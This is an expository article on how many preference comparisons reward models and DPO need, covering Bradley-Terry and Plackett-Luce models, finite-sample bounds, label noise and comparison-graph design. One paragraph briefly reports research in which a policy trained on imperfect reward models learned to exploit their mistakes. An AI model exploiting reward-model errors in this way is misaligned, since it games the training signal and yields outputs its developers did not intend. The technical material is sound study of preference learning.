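# How many comparisons preference learning needs: sample complexity with preference pairs and ranked responses

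## Preference pairs, rankings and the models behind the theorems

Preference learning is the part of language-model training that works from comparisons. A labeler, either a person or another model, compares two or more responses to one prompt and records which is better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Developers use this method when people can recognise a good answer but can't write down a rule for what makes it good. Each comparison takes money or computing time, so it matters how many are needed to reach a given accuracy. Statisticians call that number the sample complexity. Most theorems about it rely on two models of choice, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, which are both decades older than language models.

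Comparisons have a practical advantage over marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores to single texts, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

### One prompt, three kinds of label

The prompt "Why is the sky red at sunset?" might receive four responses. Response A is a correct two-sentence explanation that low sunlight crosses more air, which scatters the blue away. Response B is the same explanation padded to four paragraphs. Response C is only the phrase "because of the atmosphere". Response D is the false claim that the Sun cools down in the evening.

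A labeler comparing four responses, A, B, C and D, might see only A and C and record that A is better, which gives a preference pair. A labeler who sees all four might order them A, B, C, D from best to worst, which gives a full ranking. Or the labeler might mark A as the best of the four and leave the other three unordered, which is called winner feedback. Winner feedback sets one preferred response against k = K − 1 dispreferred ones, where K is the number of responses shown (here K = 4 and k = 3).

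Developers have used all three. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers mark the best of four texts, because judging extra options takes little extra effort once a person has read the prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each of those rankings contained between 6 and 36 pairs. In theorems about rankings, each ranking counts as one of the n labels, however many pairs it contains.

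Pairs are the usual format today, but they are often derived from more detailed labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes labelers who choose a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", after which most training pipelines keep only which response was preferred and discard by how much. To build UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, researchers had a model rate several responses to each prompt, then paired the top-rated one with a random lower-rated one.

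### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

In both models, the labels depend on a reward, a number r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. Labelers tend to favour the response with the higher reward. Let the true rewards of A, B, C and D be 1, 0.5, 0 and −1.

The Bradley-Terry model covers pairs. It makes the chance of preferring y to y′ depend on the two rewards like this:

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

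Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference inside it is the reward gap. For the sunset responses the model gives:

| Pair | Reward gap | Chance that a labeler prefers the better response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; B and C | 0.5 | 62% |
| A and C; C and D | 1 | 73% |
| B and D | 1.5 | 82% |
| A and D | 2 | 88% |

So about one label in eight would put the false answer D above the good answer A. That much noise is realistic. Two independent labelers who each choose the better response with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 79% for A and D and 53% for A and B. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. If every pair had the same gap, that rate would correspond to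 a gap of about 1.6.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to rankings. Picture the labeler building the ranking from the top. The labeler picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(reward), sets it aside, picks the next best from the rest by the same rule, and carries on until none is left. If rᵢ stands for the reward of the response in position i, the chance of a whole ranking is a product of K fractions:

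P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ᵢ exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)]

The winner label needs only the fraction for i = 1. For the four responses it works out as follows.

| Response | Reward | exp(reward) | Chance of being marked best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.72 | 47% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.65 | 29% |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 17% |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 6% |

The ranking A, B, C, D has probability (2.72/5.73) × (1.65/3.02) × (1/1.37), or about 0.47 × 0.55 × 0.73 = 0.19. There are 24 possible orders, so a labeler ranking at random would produce this one about 4% of the time. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, has a probability below 0.5%.

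With these rewards, two labelers independently picking the best response would agree only 34% of the time. Measured agreement is somewhat higher. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labelers on 38% of four-way choices in a task about positive sentiment and on 46% in a summarisation task, and with one another on about 60%.

When K = 2, Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry. The last fraction in the product is always 1, because only one response remains, which leaves exp(r₁)/[exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]. The two models also agree when K is larger. In the table of winners, the odds of A against C are 47.4 to 17.4, or 2.72 to 1, the same as in a direct comparison of A with C (73.1 to 26.9). The presence of B and D does not change them. That the other responses have no effect on these odds is a strong assumption about how people choose, but it is convenient because pairs, winners and rankings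 all become evidence about the same rewards.

Only differences in reward affect these probabilities. Adding 10 to all four rewards multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels from every fraction above. The added number can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two rewards produce identical preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Labels of this kind therefore cannot show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to a different prompt, and the reward's zero point is a convention. OpenAI's team set it for InstructGPT so that answers written by labelers scored 0 on average. Changing the scale of the rewards does affect the probabilities. Doubling the rewards raises the chance of preferring A to B from 62% to 73%.

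Whether real preferences fit this pattern is an open question. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) covers the case where no difference of scores can reproduce them.

### From labels to a reward

Fitting a reward means running the model backwards: the labels are known and the rewards are not. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. In practice a computer minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. For one pair in which the labeler preferred y to y′, the loss is

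−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

and the total is the average over all n pairs. For rankings and winners, the Plackett-Luce probability takes the place of σ.

A trained model's learned margin is the difference between the scores it assigns to two responses. A model that scores A and D equally has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 whichever response the labeler preferred. With a margin of 2 in favour of A, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler preferred A and 2.13 if the labeler preferred D. This large loss for being confident and wrong keeps the fit from increasing every margin without limit, as long as some labels contradict it. Because the labels are noisy, even a perfect reward with the true gap of 2 has an average loss of 0.37 on this pair.

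Theorems need some limit on what the reward can look like. The most common one is linearity:

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y)

The vector φ(x, y) holds d numbers, the features, that describe the prompt and response. The vector θ holds the d weights to be estimated from the labels. The sunset example fits with d = 2. Give A the features (1, 0), B (0, 1), C (0, 0) and D (−1, 0), and set θ = (1, 0.5). The rewards are then 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of a label depends on θ only through its inner product with the difference between the two feature vectors, so fitting the reward is logistic regression on those differences. For A and D the difference is (2, 0), so labels comparing them give no information about the second weight, however many people provide them.

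In a language model, the features don't have such clear meanings. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take φ to be the output of a pretrained network with its last layer removed. Real reward models also have a linear layer on top that turns the network's final internal state into one score. For the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues trained, d would be 1,280. Zhu and colleagues simplify the problem by holding φ fixed and learning only θ, whereas OpenAI's team could also train the layers underneath, which changed the features. Zhu and colleagues also cap the lengths of φ and θ, so the reward gap between any two responses is at most a constant R.

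### Two ways to use the data

Developers usually ultimately want a policy, meaning a model that writes responses, rather than a reward. They can get one from labels in two ways.

The older route has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the labels, then let the policy write responses, score them with the reward model and adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to raise the score. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. In symbols, the policy π maximises

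average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. OpenAI's team built InstructGPT this way, with rankings on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 prompts, without any human labels, for the reinforcement learning.

The other route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It trains the policy on preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. For a pair in which the labeler preferred y to y′, the loss is

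−log σ( β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)] )

The policy that solves the penalised problem above is π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss. The prompt term cancels because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

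DPO also fits a Bradley-Terry model, with β log(π/π₀) as the reward, so the learned margin between two responses measures a change in their relative probabilities. With β = 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, a margin of 2 between A and D requires the policy to shift the log-odds of the two responses by 20 relative to the reference, which multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. Such a large change is possible because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens, perhaps hundreds of them, so small changes at each token compound.

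Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. The loss also has a Plackett-Luce version for rankings, but Lambert says practitioners use it far less.

### How to read a finite-sample bound

Most results on sample complexity take the form of an inequality. Zhu and colleagues give a typical one for pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

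error ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n]

The error here is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the learned margin and the true reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. Other theorems bound other quantities, such as the reward the final policy loses, so two bounds that look alike may guarantee different things.

The probability is over the random draw of labels. If we repeatedly collected a fresh set of n labels and fitted a reward to each set, then with δ = 0.05 the error would exceed the bound in at most 5% of repetitions in the long run. The bound can't tell us whether the dataset we have is one of those exceptions. Higher confidence loosens the bound only slightly. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9, which is small compared with a d of 1,280, so authors often shorten the bound to C√(d/n).

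Solving for n gives the sample complexity: an error of at most ε is guaranteed once n reaches C²d/ε². Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many. The formula is useful for these proportions, but not for deciding how many labels to order, because authors rarely work out the value of C and the label count grows with its square. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 128,000 labels if C = 1 and 1.15 million if C = 3. C does not depend on n, d or δ, but in the full version of this theorem it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards allowed.

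The inequality above is an upper bound for one method, maximum likelihood, which does no worse than this on any problem that meets the assumptions. The bound shows that a certain number of labels is enough, but not that so many are necessary, because the method may do better than the proof guarantees. If an upper bound gets worse as some quantity grows, the problem itself may be getting harder, or the proof may be loose.

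A lower bound establishes what is necessary for any possible method. Zhu and colleagues prove one for the reward that a policy loses. For any procedure that turns the n pairs into a policy, there is a problem within their assumptions where the loss is at least a constant times √(d/n), given enough data and a fixed quality of coverage (how well the compared responses represent the good ones). Statisticians call a method minimax-optimal when its upper bound matches the lower bound apart from constants, which means no algorithm can improve the rate across the whole class of problems. Because the lower bound describes the hardest problem in the class, a particular set of prompts and labelers may be much easier.

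## What it means to have learned a preference

Someone who asks how many comparisons it takes to learn a preference may have any of four goals in mind:

- to find out which of two responses has the higher reward;
- to estimate the size of the reward gap between them;
- to predict which response labelers will prefer in pairs that nobody has labelled yet;
- to obtain a policy that writes responses with high reward.

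Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. For example, the four sunset responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. Suppose three training runs gave them the scores below.

| Learned scores | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Largest error in a gap | Top-scored response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.01 | 6 of 6 | 1.98 | A |
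| Scrambled | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 of 6 | 3 | A |
| Close | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 5 of 6 | 0.6 | B |

The shrunken scores put every pair in the right order but understate every gap by a factor of 100. Training a policy on them with β = 0.1 would raise the odds of A against D by a factor of only 1.2, instead of nearly 500 million. The scrambled scores do no better than guessing on pairs, but using them to pick the best of the four still gives A. The close scores have the smallest errors in the gaps but lead to picking B, whose reward is 0.5 lower than A's. None of the three sets of scores helps with a fifth response, because each is only a list of four numbers.

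### Finding the order of one pair

The simplest case is one pair that many labelers judge independently, with the majority deciding. Let ε be the amount by which the better response's chance of winning exceeds one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent, bounded observations strays from its expected value, gives

P(the majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires n ≥ log(20)/(2ε²), or about 1.5/ε². At a reward gap of 0.5, the better response wins 62.2% of the time, so ε is 0.122 and about 100 labels are enough. At a gap of 0.1, it wins 52.5% of the time, and about 2,400 labels are needed. For small gaps, ε is roughly a quarter of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed.

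Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative estimates because it must hold for every kind of bounded observation. Using the binomial distribution directly lowers the two figures to about 45 and 1,080. The dependence on the square of the gap remains, and no method can remove it. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a lower bound for a test that is given the size of the gap and has to decide only its direction. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the error rate is at most 5%, such a test needs at least 14 labels at a gap of 0.5 and 325 at a gap of 0.1.

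All these counts assume that the developer knows the gap, which is rarely true. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) avoid this assumption in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* with a routine that collects labels until one response is clearly ahead, up to a cap of log(2/δ)/(2ε²) labels. It picks the better response with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that response's advantage is at least ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε set for a gap of 0.5, the cap is 123 labels, and the routine stops well before that for pairs with much larger gaps. For closer pairs, it still picks a winner at the cap, but without the guarantee.

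### Estimating the size of the gap

When the gap between two responses is large, their order is easy to find, but the size of the gap is hard to measure. At a gap of 5, the better response wins 99.3% of the time, so a single label almost always gives the right order. But a gap of 5.5 would produce nearly the same labels, because it raises the win rate only to 99.6%. Increasing the gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the win rate much more, from 50% to 62%.

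If the better response wins with probability p, one Bradley-Terry label carries p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the gap between the two responses' scores. That is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, about 1/38 as much. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare pairs with a large gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

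In large samples, the best estimate has variance 1/(n p(1 − p)), which determines the number of labels n needed for a given precision. The table compares this number with the number of labels that Hoeffding's inequality gives for learning the order.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Labels to find the order | Information per label, relative to a gap of 0 | Labels to estimate the gap to within 0.5 |
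|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,400 | 1.00 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100 | 0.94 | 65 |
| 1 | 73% | 29 | 0.79 | 78 |
| 2 | 88% | 11 | 0.42 | 146 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 | 0.03 | 2,300 |

Both label counts are for 95% confidence. With 62 labels on a pair whose gap is 0.1, a developer would know that the two responses are about equally good, but not which is better. For many purposes that is enough, because choosing the worse one lowers the reward by only 0.1.

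At a reward gap of 5, about half of all batches of 100 labels would be unanimous. Unanimous labels are most probable under an infinite gap, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate. This is one reason theorems cap the reward gap at a constant R.

### When a rough estimate gives the right order

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) connects the two goals with a simple rule. If the error in the learned margin is smaller than the true reward gap, the learned margin has the right sign, because the error would have to be at least as large as the gap to bring the margin to zero. The smallest gap among the sunset responses is 0.5, so any reward whose margins are all off by less than that will order the six pairs correctly. The close scores in the first table are off by 0.6 on the gap between A and B, and they reverse that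 pair.

The rule is sufficient but not necessary. The shrunken scores understate the gap between A and D by 1.98, and a learned margin of 10 would overstate it by 8, but the order is right in both cases. An error reverses the order only when it goes in the opposite direction to the true gap and is larger than that gap.

A reward model's accuracy on pairs is therefore at least the share of pairs whose error is smaller than their gap. Pukdee and colleagues tested the role of the gap by training small neural networks on simulated comparisons among 16 items. In one version they kept the original scores, and in the other they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order. The networks learned the evenly spaced version more accurately when comparisons were few, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. It was largest for pairs whose original scores were closest, as one would expect from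 the rule. They also develop the rule into a theorem that combines the size of the gaps with how well the comparisons connect the responses.

### Predicting preferences nobody has recorded

In a typical training set for a reward model, each response appears in only one comparison, whereas the earlier example had 2,400 labels for one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such datasets with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing language models. Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. One label cannot establish the order of a close pair, so a reward model has to combine evidence from many prompts through shared features. Reward models are fitted in order to score responses outside the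 dataset.

A measure of success at this has to allow for noisy labels. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, by Wills and colleagues, uses contextual preference accuracy, written P(f). This is the probability that the sign of the learned margin f agrees with a fresh label on a new prompt and two new responses from the same source as the training data. A margin of zero gets half credit. The best possible value, P*, comes from always choosing the response that most labelers would prefer, and it is below 100% whenever labelers disagree. For the sunset responses, with the six pairs equally common, P* is 73%. Pukdee and colleagues instead measure accuracy against the true order, so a perfect reward, which scores 73% here, would score 100% on their measure.

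Training does not maximise this accuracy directly. It minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, also called logistic loss. The average of that loss over fresh labels is the logistic risk L(f), and its lowest possible value, L*, belongs to a model that predicts the true probability of every label. The difference L(f) − L* is the excess logistic risk. A calibration inequality links it to accuracy:

P* − P(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L*)

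To prove the inequality, suppose labelers prefer one response with probability η and the model predicts q. The excess loss on that pair is the KL divergence between coin flips with those probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, |η − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. The model falls short of the best possible accuracy only if q and η are not on the same side of one half, and then by at most 2|η − q|. Combining these two bounds gives the inequality for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it because the square root is concave. Wills and colleagues present this as a standard property of logistic loss and apply it to DPO.

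An excess risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees an accuracy within 14 percentage points of the best possible. Tightening the guarantee to 1.4 points requires an excess risk of 0.0001. The converse does not hold, because accuracy can be good even when excess risk is high. The shrunken scores, for example, have the best possible accuracy on the sunset pairs, but their excess risk of 0.135 guarantees only an accuracy within 52 points of the best.

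The inequality helps predict which response wins, but it gives much weaker assurance about the size of the reward gap between responses. Sun and colleagues convert an error in probability into an error in the gap by dividing by p(1 − p), so when p is close to 0 or 1, a tiny error in probability can correspond to a large error in the gap. How far the excess risk can fall is a separate question. For preferences that no single reward can reproduce, Wills and colleagues bound it with a quantity called triangle-curl.

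Even perfect accuracy doesn't show that a model trained with DPO is more likely to write the preferred responses, because the learned margin is relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy was 100 times as likely to write the vague answer C as the good answer A, and training raised the odds of A over C tenfold. The margin has the right sign, but the model is still ten times as likely to write C. Both responses may also have become less likely during training. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities of the two responses directly. Most of the leading preference-tuned models of the time gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets.

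### Obtaining a good policy

Whether a correct order is enough for a good policy depends on how the developer uses the reward. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order matters, so a reward model that orders every pair correctly is optimal. For this reason, Sun and colleagues favor training reward models to get the order right and dropping the Bradley-Terry requirement of accurate probabilities, which they call "a potentially harder problem".

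Their argument does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The training signal comes from differences in score among the responses the policy is likely to write. A reward model can rank those responses perfectly and still give them nearly identical scores, which leaves almost no training signal. Rescaling would fix the uniformly shrunken scores in the first table, but not a reward model whose scores vary widely across improbable responses and very little across likely ones.

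Razin and colleagues proved this separation for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, then tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model in place of human judgment. They built one reward model with perfect accuracy and tightly bunched scores. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of these imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to exploit their mistakes.

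Accuracy does help in less contrived comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped and used each in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

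*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a similar result. Low scores on it roughly predicted poor results with PPO, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. The top scorers often failed to improve the policy at all when they and the policy had started from different base models. Razin and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They prove that the same reward model can separate one policy's likely responses well but hardly separate another's at all.

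## How many pairs are needed to estimate a reward

The number of labelled pairs needed to estimate a linear reward grows in proportion to d, its number of weights. Zhu and colleagues prove this for maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. The short form of their bound, given earlier, had a single constant C. In full, with probability at least 1 − δ,

mean squared error on the compared pairs ≤ c · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

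where γ = 1/(2 + exp(−R) + exp(R))

Here c is a fixed number, while γ depends on R, the largest reward gap allowed, and becomes exponentially small as R grows.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that labelers compared. If they compared only the sunset responses A and D, the gap between B and C would remain unknown, because it depends only on the second weight. The lemma handles such cases with a small extra term that caps the length of θ, which limits the error in weights the data leave undetermined. The term can be dropped when the comparisons determine every weight.

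The lemma printed in Zhu and colleagues' paper has LB in the exponent of γ, where R appears above. L is their cap for the feature vectors and B is their cap for θ, so rewards lie between −LB and LB, and two of them can differ by as much as 2LB. The lemma's proof uses 2LB, as does the paper's theorem on rankings split into pairs, so the correct reading is R = 2LB. If LB is 5, γ is about 1/150 with the printed exponent and 1/22,000 with the correct one.

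### Noise, curvature and the error

The loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the weights. With unlimited labels, its lowest point would be at the true weights, θ*. A finite set of noisy labels shifts the lowest point, and the proof bounds the size of that shift.

The noise appears as a slope at θ*, where the bowl would otherwise be flat. For each pair, let V be the label (1 if the first response won, 0 if it lost) minus the true probability of a win, and let x be the difference between the two feature vectors. The slope is the average of −V·x over the n pairs. Each V has mean zero and is never larger than 1 in size, so the terms largely cancel. Zhu and colleagues measure the slope in each direction relative to how much the compared pairs vary in that direction. On this scale, each of the d directions contributes at most 1/n to the expected squared slope, which makes d/n in total. A concentration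 inequality turns this average into a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

g² ≤ c₁ · (d + log(1/δ)) / n

where g is the size of the slope and c₁ is another fixed number. This is where d enters the bound: the noise can push the estimate in d independent directions.

The more sharply the loss curves, the less noise shifts its minimum away from θ*. For a pair with margin z, the second derivative of the loss is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). This is the Fisher information again, which shrinks as the gap grows. The caps keep every margin between −R and R, so the second derivative is at least γ = σ(R)(1 − σ(R)).

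Now let e be the root-mean-square error of the estimate on the compared pairs. Moving from θ* to the estimate can lower the loss by at most g·e through the slope, while curvature raises it by at least γe²/2. The maximum likelihood estimate has, by definition, a loss no higher than that of θ*. Therefore

γe²/2 ≤ g·e, which gives e ≤ 2g/γ

Squaring this and inserting the limit on g² gives the lemma.

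### How much of the exponential factor is real

For large R, γ is close to exp(−R), which is roughly the chance that the worse response wins when the gap is R. The number of labels in the lemma is proportional to 1/γ².

| Largest gap R | γ | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 485 million |

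Raising R from 2 to 5 thus multiplies the number of labels in the guarantee by about 250.

In large samples the actual error grows more slowly. The proof combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible curvature, and these do not occur together. If the better response wins with probability p, the variance of V is p(1 − p), exactly the same as the curvature. At a gap of 5, nearly all the labels agree and the variance of V is only 0.0066, yet the proof allows for values as large as 1. With the true variance, the squared error for a single pair is about

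[p(1 − p)/n] / [p(1 − p)]² = 1/(n p(1 − p))

so one power of the curvature cancels. The same happens with many features. Zhu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate in large samples is the inverse of the Fisher information, which makes the mean squared error at most d/(γn). Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, put the information in one comparison between 1/(4 exp(R)) and 1/4, so the variance in their theory also contains only one factor of exp(R).

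Even d/(γn) is pessimistic, because it applies the largest gap to every compared pair. For the sunset responses, which have two features and a largest gap of 2, the lemma's expression d/(γ²n) is 181/n before its constant, and d/(γn) is 19/n. If all six pairs are equally common, calculating the inverse Fisher information directly gives 11.6/n, so 1,000 labels would leave a typical error of about 0.11.

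The number of labels needed for a large sample also depends on R, because wide gaps often produce unanimous batches, which give no finite estimate. When Han and colleagues bound the errors of all pairs at once, instead of the variance for one pair, the squared error again includes a factor of exp(2R).

Some growth with R is unavoidable. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the smallest achievable worst-case error becomes infinite if the scores can be arbitrarily far apart. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Some algorithms for learning a policy avoid the exponential factor, as the next section explains.

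### The matching lower bound

Shah and colleagues study d items, each with its own score, which is the linear model with one feature per item, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. They prove that once n is large enough, the worst-case expected squared error on the compared pairs is at least a constant times d/n for every estimator. For maximum likelihood, this error is at most a larger constant times d/n. Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument shows that their own bound is optimal.

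The proof of the lower bound uses a set of score vectors called a packing. Its vectors are far enough apart that confusing two of them would be a substantial error, but close enough that they predict almost the same labels. The number of vectors can grow exponentially with d, so identifying the right one takes an amount of information proportional to d. Each label provides little information, so with too few labels every estimator must confuse some of the vectors.

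The two bounds match in d and n, so the theorem settles how the error scales with the number of items and labels. They do not match in R. As R grows, the factor in the upper bound rises while the factor in the lower bound falls. Based on the paper's definitions, these factors already differ by a factor of about 1,200 at R = 2, excluding numerical constants, so the effect of large gaps on the error is much less certain.

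Shah and colleagues find that the error scales with d and n in the same way for numeric ratings with normally distributed noise as for comparisons, even though a comparison gives at most one bit. Which format is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, not on the size of the dataset.

The large-sample variance gives a more usable number than either bound. Each label provides the most information, 1/4, when the two responses are equally good. The mean squared error is then 4d/n, which corresponds to C = 2 in the short form of the bound. With 1,280 fixed features, a typical error of 0.1 would take 512,000 labels, and larger reward gaps between responses would increase that number.

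### Which items to compare

A developer can divide 1,000 comparisons among pairs of 11 items in several ways. A chain compares item 1 with item 2, item 2 with item 3 and so on, 100 times for each of the ten links. A star compares one central item with each of the other ten 100 times. The developer could also compare all 55 pairs about 18 times each.

Statisticians draw such a plan as a comparison graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that are compared. Han and colleagues show that, in large samples, the variance of an estimated score difference equals the effective resistance between the two items in an electrical network. Each line is a resistor with resistance equal to 1 divided by the total information in its comparisons. If all 11 items are equally good, 100 comparisons give 25 units of information, so the resistance is 1/25 = 0.04 and the standard error is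 √0.04 = 0.20.

Resistances in series add up. The ends of the chain are ten links apart, so the estimated difference between their rewards has a variance of 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 and a standard error of 0.63. Two outer items of the star are two links apart, so the standard error of their difference is √(2 × 0.04) = 0.28.

Parallel routes lower the resistance. When the developer compares all pairs, the 18 direct comparisons between two items would alone give a standard error of 0.47. Adding the nine indirect routes, one through each of the other items, lowers it to 0.20.

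| Plan | Comparisons per link | Error on compared pairs | Error on the hardest pair | Typical error over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Star | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| All pairs | about 18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The error on compared pairs is √(4 × 10/1,000) = 0.2 for all three plans, so a bound on that error cannot show which plan is better. The 10 is the number of free scores, since one of the 11 scores can be set to zero.

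Shah and colleagues bound the total squared error of such plans across all d scores, using the spectral gap, an eigenvalue that is small when the graph has a bottleneck. No plan can achieve an error below order d²/n. Comparing all pairs reaches this limit, and so does a star. A chain has an error of at least order d³/n, so its disadvantage grows as items are added. A barbell, in which two groups of items are fully compared internally but joined by a single pair, is also inefficient because every comparison between the groups depends on that pair.

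Comparing every pair of d items requires at least d(d − 1)/2 labels. For smaller budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend expanders, which are graphs where each item is compared with only a few others but no bottleneck separates one part from the rest. An expander matches the d²/n rate and can work with a number of labels proportional to d.

These rankings treat R as fixed, so they don't show a weakness of the star. Suppose the central item's reward is 5 higher than that of the other ten, which are equally good. The central item then wins nearly every comparison, and the standard error of the difference between two outer items rises from 0.28 to 1.7. When all pairs are compared, the same outlier raises the standard error of the difference between two ordinary items only from 0.20 to 0.21, because those two are still compared with each other and with the eight other ordinary items.

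Han and colleagues extend the theory to uneven graphs, in which some items are compared far more often than others. Their bound on the error for a given pair has one part that depends on the effective resistance between the two items and another that depends on the spectral gap of the whole graph. Let nᵢ and nⱼ be the numbers of comparisons involving each of the two items. If the graph is well connected and no two items are compared more than once, the effective resistance, counting each comparison as one unit, is close to 1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ, so it matters little which other items the two were compared with.

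This theory requires a connected graph, which most reward-model datasets would not provide. Each response is typically compared only once, so the graph consists of thousands of separate pairs that can be connected only through shared features. Zhu and colleagues point out that when each item has its own feature, the matrix that measures variation among the compared pairs is the graph's Laplacian, which determines the spectral gap. With general features, a bottleneck is a combination of features that hardly differs between the two responses in each compared pair.

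### Rewards that are not linear

The proof for linear rewards does not carry over easily to neural networks whose inner layers are also trained. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the new bound includes a term that does not vanish however many labels are collected. They leave removing that term as an open problem.

Pukdee and colleagues take a different approach, which applies to any class of bounded rewards. They define the connectivity of a dataset as

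λ = minimum over f and g of [average of (Δf − Δg)² over the compared pairs] / [variance of f − g over the test responses]

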